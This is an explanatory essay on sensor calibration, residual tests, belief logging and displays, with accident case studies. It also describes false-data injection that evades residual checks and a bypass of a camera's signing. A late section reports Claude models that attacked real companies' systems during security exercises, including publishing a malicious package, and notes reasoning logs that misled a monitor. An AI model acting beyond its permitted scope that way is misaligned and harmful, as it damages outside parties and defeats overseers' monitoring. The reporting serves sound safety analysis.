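Metrologists distinguish the *indication*, the number an instrument gives, from the *measured value*, the value someone infers from it for the quantity being measured. They state the *uncertainty* as a spread of values around the measured value. Suppose sensor A outputs a current that rises from 4 milliamps when the tank is empty to 20 milliamps when the water is 3.0 m deep. An indication of 14.67 milliamps corresponds to a measured value of 2.00 m, with an uncertainty of perhaps 2 cm.

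Calibration connects the two. IAS (2022), a body that accredits laboratories, reproduces the definition from the international vocabulary of measurement, which has two steps. Under specified conditions, a technician first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to values supplied by measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both. The technician then uses that relation to work out how to get a measurement result from any indication. For sensor A, this means filling the tank to several heights on a certified ruler, noting the current at each, and fitting a formula:

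level = 3.0 m × (current − 4) / 16

The log should record the current, the level, and the calibration used to calculate the level. If the ruler later turns out to be a centimetre short, anyone can recalculate the old levels.

A sensor's calibration is valid only under the specified conditions. If the owner fills the tank with a solvent 20% less dense than water, 2.00 m of solvent exerts the same pressure as 1.60 m of water, so sensor A reads 1.60 m. The sensor is not broken, and its calibration certificate may still be in date.

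### The residual test

With three sensors, software can test the readings against each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard method, which grid control centres use to find bad meters. It starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H contains what engineers know about the system, namely how each reading would depend on the state if the sensors were perfect. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more precise sensors. It then calculates the *residual*, the difference between each reading and the value the estimate predicts for it:

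r = z − Hx̂

For the tank, x is a single number, the water level, and all three sensors should read that number, so H is a column of three ones. If the sensors are equally precise, x̂ is the average of their readings.

| Situation | A | B | C | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All healthy | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.01 | −0.01, +0.01, 0.00 |
| C faulty | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.40 | 2.14 | −0.14, −0.12, +0.26 |
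| A and B raised by 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.01 | 2.28 | +0.12, +0.14, −0.27 |
| All three raised by 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 2.41 | −0.01, +0.01, 0.00 |

When C is faulty, it has by far the largest residual. If the software recalculates without C, the estimate becomes 2.01 m and the remaining residuals shrink to a centimetre.

To decide when residuals are too large, the software takes the square root of the sum of their squares and compares it with a threshold. For the faulty C, the result is 0.32 m. If the sensors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the false-alarm rate follows from the threshold. At 3.0 cm, 1% of tests on healthy sensors raise an alarm, which means 864 false alarms a day if the software runs the test every second. A threshold of 5.7 cm reduces this to about one every four months, but a single test then has only about an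 even chance of detecting a 7 cm fault in one sensor and about a 6% chance of detecting a 5 cm fault. If the noise varies independently from second to second, a lasting 5 cm error will usually still raise an alarm within a minute, but one that lasts a few seconds will probably go undetected.

The usefulness of residuals also depends on the number of sensors. With one sensor, the estimate always equals the reading, so the residual is zero however wrong the sensor is. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but their residuals are equal and opposite, so they do not show which sensor is at fault. Three can single out a faulty sensor if the other two are right. In the table's third row, two sensors are wrong, and the largest residual belongs to C, the only healthy one. Liu and colleagues note that power engineers have long known of this problem with related errors and have developed more elaborate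 methods for identifying the bad meters. Those methods still rely on large residuals to detect an error.

### The errors that no residual reveals

In the table's last row, the estimate is wrong by 0.40 m and the residuals are identical to those of healthy sensors. Liu and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose someone adds an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c is any list of numbers. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

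(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The reason is that Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the physical state really changed by c. Three healthy sensors in 2.41 m of water and three falsified ones in 2.01 m give the same data, so no threshold can separate them.

An attacker on the tank has to alter all three sensors to do this. A power grid is more exposed, because each state variable affects only the meters near it. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker who controlled just 10 of those meters could give one chosen state variable a specific false value. They also prove that anyone who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable error, whichever meters they are. Another version of the attack hides an imperfect match within the threshold's allowance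 for noise.

These results come from simulation, and the attack would be hard to carry out. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which companies normally keep only in guarded control centres. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The proof also uses a linear approximation of power flow that becomes less accurate in large grids. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

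Accidents can produce the same kind of error. If the owner fills the tank with the lighter solvent to 2.00 m, all three pressure sensors give the same reading, 0.40 m too low. A technician who calibrated all three with the same faulty ruler would cause a similar problem. Agreement between sensors is therefore weak evidence that their readings are correct when they share a design, a calibration or a cable.

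### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can expose | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sensor types | Errors tied to one principle, such as liquid density | A shared calibration error | Separate spares, training and calibration |
| Inflow checked against level | Frozen sensors and sudden false jumps | A constant offset, or a very slow change | Meters on every inlet and outlet |
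| Test signals | Stuck or slow sensors, and offsets if the true value is known | Faults that begin after the test | Interrupted operation |
| Trusted hardware | Readings altered after they leave the sensor | A wrong reading at the source | Managing keys and certificates |

A float that rides on the surface is much less sensitive to density than a pressure sensor, so it would reveal the solvent error at once. Comparison is harder for cameras and other sensors that feed AI perception, because no short equation predicts every pixel of an image from the state of the street. Designers therefore usually compare what software has inferred from each sensor, such as the distance to a car based on camera data and on radar data. A mismatch may then come from the sensors or from the inference, and engineers can tell which only by examining the raw data.

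Comparing inflow with level also tests the readings against a physical law, since every 20 litres that enter this tank should raise the water by 1 cm if nothing flows out. If the flow meter had been in place during the original fault, its readings would have disagreed with those of the frozen level sensor by more than both instruments' tolerances in a little over two minutes, when the water had risen about 4 cm. The water had risen 40 cm by the time the inspector found the fault.

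This check compares changes, so it cannot detect an offset that was there from the start. It can also miss slow interference, because the flow meter has a tolerance of 2 litres per minute. Someone who raised all the level readings by 1 mm per minute could build up an error of 40 cm in under seven hours while staying within that tolerance.

A test signal is a deliberate change with a known effect. For example, staff could add 200 litres to a tank and check that every sensor's reading rises by 10 cm. A frozen sensor fails this test, but one that always reads 40 cm too high passes, because its reading still rises by the right amount. Staff need to check the sensor against a level they know independently, such as that of an empty tank, to detect the offset.

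The plant could also protect one sensor physically, for example with a locked housing and its own cable. In the tank, this is enough to reveal a false level, since an error can escape detection only by moving all three readings. Large grids need more protected meters, and Liu and colleagues mention later work that calculates the minimum number. But the software must know which sensor is protected. If C is protected and an attacker raises A and B, C has the largest residual, so a rule that discards the reading with the largest residual would remove the only trustworthy one.

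### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software skips even the simplest of these comparisons. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, describes how wrong data from one sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down.

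The sensor was a small vane that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had one on each side. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle was high, so that the controls would feel as heavy as regulations require. MCAS used only one of the two vanes. If that vane kept giving a falsely high angle, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds after the pilot finished each correction.

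The fault on the Lion Air aircraft came from maintenance. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, describes how an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor the day before the crash, after repeated speed and altitude warnings. An earlier repair had left the replacement miscalibrated. On the next flight, the flight data recorder registered a left-hand angle about 21° higher than the right.

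The engineer should have been able to catch the sensor's 21° bias during the installation test, which required moving the vane to its upper, central and lower positions and reading the angle from an onboard computer each time. The maintenance company's procedures required the engineer to write these values down, but no record existed. The engineer told investigators that the result was satisfactory and supplied photographs of the computer as evidence, but KNKT established that they showed a different aircraft. Boeing and US investigators later ran the same test on a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the sensor failed. KNKT concluded that the test could have revealed the bias, but could not determine whether the engineer had performed it properly.

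The pilots had no direct indication of the disagreement either. They saw neither angle, although the data recorder stored both and the software acted on one. Boeing had intended an "AOA DISAGREE" message to be standard on every MAX, but the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. According to HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*, the alert did not work on 80% of MAX jets, and a US House committee found that Boeing had prepared a notice to customers about the problem but never sent it.

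Opinions differ on how much the missing alert mattered. KNKT found that its absence denied the crew valid information and significantly reduced their situational awareness. In the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, committee members wrote that they had highlighted the alert as a failure of accountability, not because they considered it a safety issue. The release also quotes the FAA's acting head as saying that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design. The crew of the flight before the crash had the same faulty sensor and no alert, and they landed in Jakarta. The missing alert therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, though a working one would have pointed to the sensor.

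The corrected software compares the readings from the two vanes and prevents MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5°. This comparison cannot show which vane is wrong, but that is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The software also lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle rises, limits how far MCAS can move the tail, and enables the disagreement message on every aircraft.

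Comparing the two vanes' readings would still miss an equal error in both. The FAA therefore required airlines to test every MAX before it returned to service. In the test, a fixture holds each vane at a known angle while a technician checks the reading. A final independent check for bias was also added to the sensor's repair manual. Both measures compare the sensor with a physical reference, like the dipstick in the tank.

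### What a signature on sensor data proves

Trusted hardware is meant to let an investigator tell where sensor data, such as the photographs from Denpasar, came from. A common method is a *cryptographic signature*. The device computes a short code from the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the signed one. A certificate links the key to the device or its maker, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the secret key.

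The main standard for recording the provenance of images comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. In an example from its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera takes a photograph and attaches a set of statements about itself, a thumbnail, and hashes that tie the statements to the image. The camera then signs the package. The specification bases trust on the identity of the signer. C2PA's explainer for general readers states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

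A valid signature on the tank reading of "2.0 m" would show that the reading was signed with sensor A's key and had not been changed since. The frozen sensor would still have produced a valid signature on 2.0 m every second while the water rose to 2.4 m. The signature would show that the reading came from sensor A only if the key had never left the device.

A device's signature on a file also doesn't prove that its sensor recorded the image, as Nikon found in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he used the camera's multiple-exposure function to combine a picture from a camera without C2PA with a neutral image, such as a black one. The Z6III signed the result as its own, without Horshack having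 to break any cryptography. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a second experiment, in which the camera signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, not a photograph of a screen showing it.

Nikon suspended the service in early September and later announced that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Invalidating the certificates also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs taken in those weeks, because nothing in the signature distinguished them from forgeries. Cameras that already held certificates could still sign new images after the suspension, as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service.

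Revoking the certificates did not fully solve the problem either. PetaPixel reports that the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept forged images whose signatures were no longer valid. With that check switched on, the tools rejected the images. Nikon is therefore responsible for firmware that signed what the sensor had not recorded, and whoever configures a verification tool is responsible for whether it checks for revocation. Almost a year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that the authenticity service was still disabled.

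A person can also fake a photo without touching the camera's software, by placing a screen in front of the lens. The camera then adds a valid signature to a picture of a scene that was not physically there. To help detect this, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records information at capture that helps verify whether the subject was three-dimensional. A scene staged with real objects would still pass, and Sony states that the system does not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true. As of December 2026, it covers still images only.

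The same limit would have applied in Denpasar. Signed photographs with a trustworthy time and place could have shown whether they were taken during the installation test. To connect them to the accident aircraft, investigators would still have needed an identifying detail in the picture, such as a serial number, and a written record of the values, which the engineer did not make.

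## Recording what the system believes apart from its evidence

Even when the sensors work, software must estimate the physical state from their readings. Suppose the tank's flow meter has an alarm that sounds if water enters after the controller has ordered the valve closed. The alarm occasionally sounds without cause or fails to sound when it should. One alarm should therefore raise the controller's estimated probability that the valve is stuck, but not to certainty, and the log should record how much the estimate rose and why.

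### Belief states and filtering

A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the possible physical states, given the evidence so far. The valve in this example is either stuck or not, so the system's belief state for the valve is a pair of probabilities, such as "stuck 1%, not stuck 99%". Its belief state for the water level is a curve showing how probable each height is.

*Filtering* keeps a belief state up to date by repeating two steps. The prediction step carries the old belief forward, using a model of how the world changes and what the system's own actions do. The update step uses Bayes' rule to adjust the result to a new observation:

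predicted(x′) = sum over all x of P(x′ | x, a) × old(x)

new(x′) = P(o | x′) × predicted(x′) / P(o)

Here x is a possible earlier state, a is the system's action, x′ is a possible state after the action, and o is the observation. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Acting with Reasoning*, describes how a robot that estimates its position only from its own movements accumulates small errors each time a wheel slips, until the estimate is useless. The tank's controller would have the same problem if it calculated the level from the inflow alone. With the flow meter's tolerance of 2 litres per minute, the estimate could be 6 cm off after an hour. The belief about the level should therefore become less certain as the last level reading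 gets older.

### One alarm, two alarms and a copy

Suppose one order in a hundred leaves the valve stuck. After an order to close, the prediction step gives a 1% probability that the valve is stuck. The flow alarm sounds 95% of the time if the valve is stuck and 2% of the time if it is not.

In 10,000 such orders, the valve sticks 100 times, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It closes properly 9,900 times, and the alarm sounds for 198 of those. Of the 293 alarms, 95 are real, so one alarm raises the probability of a stuck valve from 1% to about 32%. The alarm multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 95/2, or 47.5.

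A minute later the controller receives another alarm message. What it should conclude depends on where the message came from.

| Source of the second message | Multiplies the odds by | Probability that the valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| An independent alarm with the same error rates | 47.5 | 96% |
| An alarm on the same power supply, which sounds half the time when the first alarm is false | 1.9 | 48% |
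| The plant's alarm panel, forwarding the first alarm | 1 | 32% |

A forwarded copy arrives whenever the original alarm sounds, whether or not the valve is stuck, so it adds no information. Software that counted the copy as new evidence would report 96% and might shut off the building's water unnecessarily.

The controller receives two alarm messages in all three cases. To distinguish a copy from a new alarm, the system needs to include the original measurement's identifier in each message and list the identifiers of the supporting measurements in each belief log entry. A shared power supply is harder to handle because the two alarms are separate measurements with different identifiers. Engineers have to find that dependence in the wiring diagram and include it in the model.

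These links also let the software remove evidence. If a technician later finds that the first alarm was part of a wiring test, the software can repeat the calculation without that alarm and return to 1%. A log that contains only "32%" does not show which evidence to remove.

### Two clocks for every belief

Pissarra and Souza give each of their five objects its own symbol. The true state at time t is x_t, an observation is o_t, and the belief is b_τ(x_t). Each piece of evidence has four timestamps, and the system calculates a simulated state for a hypothetical action. They argue that the errors they diagnose in clinical AI come from confusing neighbouring objects in this list, most often by treating the accumulated evidence as the belief. A hospital system does this when it presents a patient's last kidney test, now fourteen months old, as current kidney function.

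The belief has two time indices because "what did the system believe?" is incomplete without them:

b_τ(x_t) = P(X_t = x | all evidence and actions known to the system by τ)

Here t is the time the belief is about, and τ is the time the system held it. The prediction step uses the known actions, so if someone opens the tank's drain by hand and does not record it, the predicted level will be too high.

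In the original fault, before the tank had a flow meter, the dipstick result reached the system late. Suppose the inspector measured 2.4 m at 14:20 (the event time), wrote it in a notebook at 14:25 (the documentation time) and typed it into the plant's system at 15:00 (the arrival time). The estimator first used it at 15:01 (the awareness time), and nobody had acted on it before then.

- b_14:30(x_14:20), the belief at 14:30 about the level at 14:20, is close to 2.0 m, because only the frozen sensor had reported.
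- b_15:01(x_14:20), the belief at 15:01 about the same moment, is mostly near 2.4 m. Some probability stays near 2.0 m in case the inspector misread the dipstick.
- b_15:01(x_15:01), the belief at 15:01 about the present, is that the tank is probably full. At 2 cm per minute, the water reached the 3 m rim at 14:50.

Software that treats 2.4 m as the level at 15:01 would calculate that the tank has 60 cm to spare, even though it has been overflowing for eleven minutes. An investigator needs a record of what the controller believed at 14:30 to judge what it did then. If the software overwrites old beliefs whenever it receives new information about the past, the controller will appear to have believed all along that the water was rising.

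The two readings for 14:20 also contradict each other. Averaging them gives 2.2 m, a level that neither instrument supports. Pissarra and Souza recommend keeping both pieces of evidence, dividing belief between them, and showing the conflict as unresolved until new evidence or a person settles it. In their example, a patient's hospital discharge list includes a blood thinner, but a later list from a clinic omits it, and the clinic may not have known about the hospital stay. If a system simply picks one list, it hides a discrepancy that a doctor needs to ask about.

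They also propose two separate labels for every claim. The *origin* records how the claim arose, such as whether someone observed it or software inferred it. The *status* records how the claim stands given the other evidence, such as supported, contradicted or retracted. A claim cannot be stronger than what it came from, so an inference from the inspector's report is no more certain than the report.

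### Observed absent, or not measured

Silence from the flow alarm is also evidence if the alarm works. A working alarm stays silent 5% of the time if the valve is stuck and 98% of the time if it is not, so silence lowers the probability of a stuck valve from 1% to about 0.05%. If the alarm has no power, it is silent in both cases and the probability should stay at 1%. Software that treats an alarm with no power as a working one therefore underestimates the probability of a stuck valve about twentyfold. If there is a 10% chance that the alarm has no power, silence lowers the probability only to about 0.15%.

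Pissarra and Souza distinguish several kinds of absence, and use allergies to show why they matter. "No allergies documented", "patient reports no allergies", "allergy testing negative" and "allergy list not accessible" call for different actions, but a careless summary turns them all into "no known allergies". For the question of whether the tank is overflowing, the equivalents would be:

| What happened | Kind of absence | What the system may conclude |
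|---|---|---|
| A working overflow switch reads "dry" | Observed negative | Probably no overflow |
| A passer-by says that the floor looked dry | Reported negative | No overflow, if the report is reliable |
| Nobody checked | Not measured | Nothing |
| An inspector checked but wrote nothing down | Not documented | Nothing until someone asks the inspector |
| A contractor has the result on a separate system | Unavailable | Nothing until the plant obtains it |

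The last three cases leave the same blank field in the plant's log, so software should record "unknown" rather than guess the explanation. Telling the cases apart also requires records of the measuring process, such as an inspection schedule and a regular signal confirming that each sensor has power.

### Keeping predictions out of the evidence

Controllers often simulate an action before taking it. The tank's controller might calculate that opening the drain for ten minutes would lower the water to 1.8 m. Pissarra and Souza call such a result "simulated state" and require that its values never enter the evidence or the belief about the real tank. A prediction of what will happen after a real order does belong in the belief, but it is still not an observation.

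A system that stores its predictions as readings counts the same information twice and is slow to correct itself. Suppose the software predicts a level of 2.00 m and stores that figure 100 times as a sensor reading. If a real reading of 2.40 m then arrives and the estimator gives all 101 entries equal weight, the estimate rises by only 4 mm.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robotics, describes software that keeps predicted and observed versions of the world separate. The software maps a photographed garden as about 6.1 million small translucent blobs, 254 of which make up a blue ball. A robot is told first to move the ball from under a table to a spot beside a conifer, and then to put the ball on the table. If the robot planned the second task from the original map, it would look for the ball under the table.

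The software instead creates a new *revision* of the world at each stage. A predicted revision moves the ball to where the plan should leave it. A reconciled revision then adjusts the scene to match images taken after the move. Each revision has a label (observed, predicted or reconciled), a link to the revision it came from, and a record of the plan and images it is based on. The garden sequence produced five revisions, and the software could reconstruct every earlier one exactly. A reader of this history can therefore tell whether "the ball is beside the conifer" came from a plan or from images.

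The labels also distinguish real images from generated ones. This matters because no robot moved the ball. The movements were simulated, and an image-generation model produced the pictures of the garden afterwards. The depth values for those pictures came from the prediction, and the software reset the ball to its predicted position after each adjustment, so the predicted and reconciled positions were guaranteed to agree. Quartey calls the accepted revision "trusted", but notes that this does not establish that the ball arrived. On a real robot, new observations would have to be able to correct the predicted position when a grip fails. The study shows that software can keep such a history, but does not show that the history would match a real garden.

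### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
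|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
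| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history, so it had no earlier positions from which to calculate the woman's movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Objects classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as stationary.

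The woman was moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. Her positions were evidence and the classification was a belief, but when the classification changed, the software ignored the positions. A filter could have avoided this by keeping a single track of her position and speed while dividing the probability between vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and other.

Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the assumed goals were also wrong. When the classification stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB it was not designed to account for jaywalkers. A filter has a similar weakness. If its designers give a possibility zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by that zero at every update.

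The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact, and a car at that speed needs roughly 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits. By the time the software detected the danger, at 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The software then delayed braking for another second, as designed, to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. The classification errors therefore only partly explain the crash.

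Because the car had logged sensor detections and classifications separately, investigators could see that the sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. Uber also used the stored sensor data to rerun the event on newer software. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software changes, which included keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. Uber reported that the new software would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation was Uber's own and included several other changes, so it does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

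Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, criticise perception systems that give momentary sensor data priority over the accumulated model of the world. They recommend using the model to predict the next sensor readings and checking more slowly and carefully when the prediction error is large. In Tempe, each prediction that the woman was not moving would have produced such an error as soon as the sensors located her again. Bloomfield and Rushby present the approach as a long-term challenge and do not test it.

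### The beliefs of language-model agents

Uber's software had a field for the object's class, but a language-model agent usually has no such field. What the agent treats as true depends on its *context* (the text it is currently working from), the reasoning it writes as it goes, and activity inside the network that never appears as text. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that language models have no explicit model of the world, but allowed that implicit ones might emerge. Pissarra and Souza see the same practical problem in either case, because an auditor cannot look up, correct or date a belief that exists only inside the network.

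The nearest substitute is a log of the agent's stated reasoning. Such a log can be misleading, as Anthropic found when its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such incidents. The instructions for each exercise said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Throughout its reasoning, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

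In July, Anthropic had reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Several experiments on the Mythos 5 incident had led it to change its view:

- **Evidence in isolation.** Researchers showed the output of each action to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for 1%.
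- **Questions along the way.** Researchers paused the session at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did.
- **Altered evidence.** Just before the model committed to the plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with the attack about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays.
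- **Internal activity.** Researchers used a tool that translates the network's activity into text. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

The gap between 79% and 1% does not by itself prove bias, because the fresh copies had not been told that everything was a simulation, and a model that has been told this has reason to discount a realistic web page. But a strong starting belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is twice as likely if the system is real as if it is simulated. Ten independent outputs would raise the probability that the system is real to about 91%, and this session ran to almost 1,900 actions. The outputs were not fully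 independent, since one very faithful replica of the internet could explain all of them. But the model never tested that possibility systematically, and when outside machines installed its package, it dismissed even them as part of the exercise.

The altered-evidence experiment is more informative about logs, because what the model wrote changed while its behaviour did not. A log of stated reasoning can show which evidence reached a model and what it wrote in response. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that a check for bots "smells like the REAL internet", and one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. An investigator can therefore establish that the possibility of the internet being real came up in the model's reasoning. But the log cannot show that the stated conclusion caused the next action, or that a model had no doubts when it wrote none down. Stated reasoning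 can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one designed to read the reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

A log can also record a belief that has little effect on what the system does. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When researchers replayed key moments with extra evidence that the company was real, this made no difference. The model's belief about whether it had permission did matter, since a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

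Builders of such agents should save the exact context for every action as well as the reasoning. Long sessions periodically replace older messages with a summary. After one such replacement, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world effect jumped from almost zero to about 40%. Pissarra and Souza's formula assumes that a system never loses access to evidence once it has it, but a language model can, so the log should also record when each item left the context. Even an item still in the context may have no effect. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it was three turns old.

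Builders could also require the agent to record a claim before any risky action, with links to its evidence, in a store outside the context. For Opus 4.7, the claim would have been "I have permission to access this system", and the evidence would have been that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that its website was reachable from the exercise. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it did not cover one. Anthropic asked these questions in paused sessions and did not require answers before each action, so it is unknown how many attacks such a rule would prevent.

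## Showing operators what has been measured, estimated or only commanded

The tank's operator sees only the screen, not the evidence or the controller's beliefs. Suppose the flow meter reads 40 litres per minute after a command to close the valve, and the estimator correctly indicates that the valve is probably stuck. If the screen displays the commanded state, it still shows "closed", and the operator has no reason to check the valve. The tank then overflows even though the sensor reading and the controller's belief were both correct.

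The displayed state therefore needs its own definition, like any other signal. The definition of "closed" has to specify the event that makes the word appear, such as an order, a signal from a position switch, or an estimate that passes some threshold. The displayed state also needs its own record. An investigator who knows the controller's belief at 14:10 cannot assume that the operator saw it, because the display may have lagged, run out of room for a message, or shown the valve on a page that nobody had open.

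### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system at Three Mile Island opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the control room's instruments indicated that the valve was closed while cooling water escaped through it as steam.

The President's Commission on the accident found that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier and that the plant had installed the lamp in response. But the lamp showed only the command to close, so operators could not use it to tell whether the valve had stuck open again.

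The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the system lost water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel below the relief valve, and feared that the system was filling up completely. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and the exposed core suffered severe damage. The operators could have prevented the damage by leaving the pumps on, or by closing a backup valve as soon as the leak began.

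The lamp was one of several causes. The operators' training had not prepared them for this kind of leak, and they disregarded other signs of it. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A lamp that showed the valve's actual position would still have given them a direct reason to close the backup valve.

Afterwards the regulator required control rooms to show the position of these valves. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records the instruction, and the corresponding rule, listed in NRC's *References and Guidance*, is headed "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position". The measurement can come from outside the valve rather than from its moving parts. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated external sensors that detect the sound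 of escaping steam, which is much louder than the background noise of a tightly shut valve.

### Normal values during an attack

The lamp at Three Mile Island worked as designed. An attacker can also make a well-designed display show false values. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed how the equipment ran and sent normal-looking values to the monitoring systems, so the operators' screens showed no sign of the damage.

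Separate indicators for order and position would not have helped if both had received their values through the compromised controller. The operators needed at least one instrument connected to the control room independently of that controller, or a gauge on the machine itself. A stored copy of the displayed values could also have helped investigators detect a replay later. If an attacker loops a recording of normal operation, the small random variations in the readings repeat exactly, which does not happen with a working sensor.

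### What the pilots of Air France 447 saw

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, BEA, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying then raised the nose sharply, and within a minute the aircraft entered a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. It remained stalled until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

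Search teams using underwater robots recovered the flight recorders 23 months after the crash. Investigators writing for ISASI, the International Society of Air Safety Investigators, recall that they understood what had happened within hours, but needed much longer to have a chance of understanding why. The recorder stored the values displayed on the left, but the pilot flying sat on the right.

The recorder also did not capture the *flight director*, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to move the controls to reach a chosen flight path. After the autopilot disconnected, the crossbars disappeared and came back several times. BEA combined data from the flight recorder and a flight computer with maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted. It then recalculated the crossbars' positions from the speeds and the active modes.

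This worked only in part. The calculation depended on the right-hand airspeed, and BEA could not determine which of two possible histories of ice on the right-hand probe was correct. For some periods it could establish only one limit of the crossbars' position. The left display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, but for the right display BEA could give only a maximum of 61 seconds. BEA also could not tell whether the pilots had cleared any messages from the central warning screen, which has room for seven lines, so it assumed they had cleared none when it reconstructed that screen.

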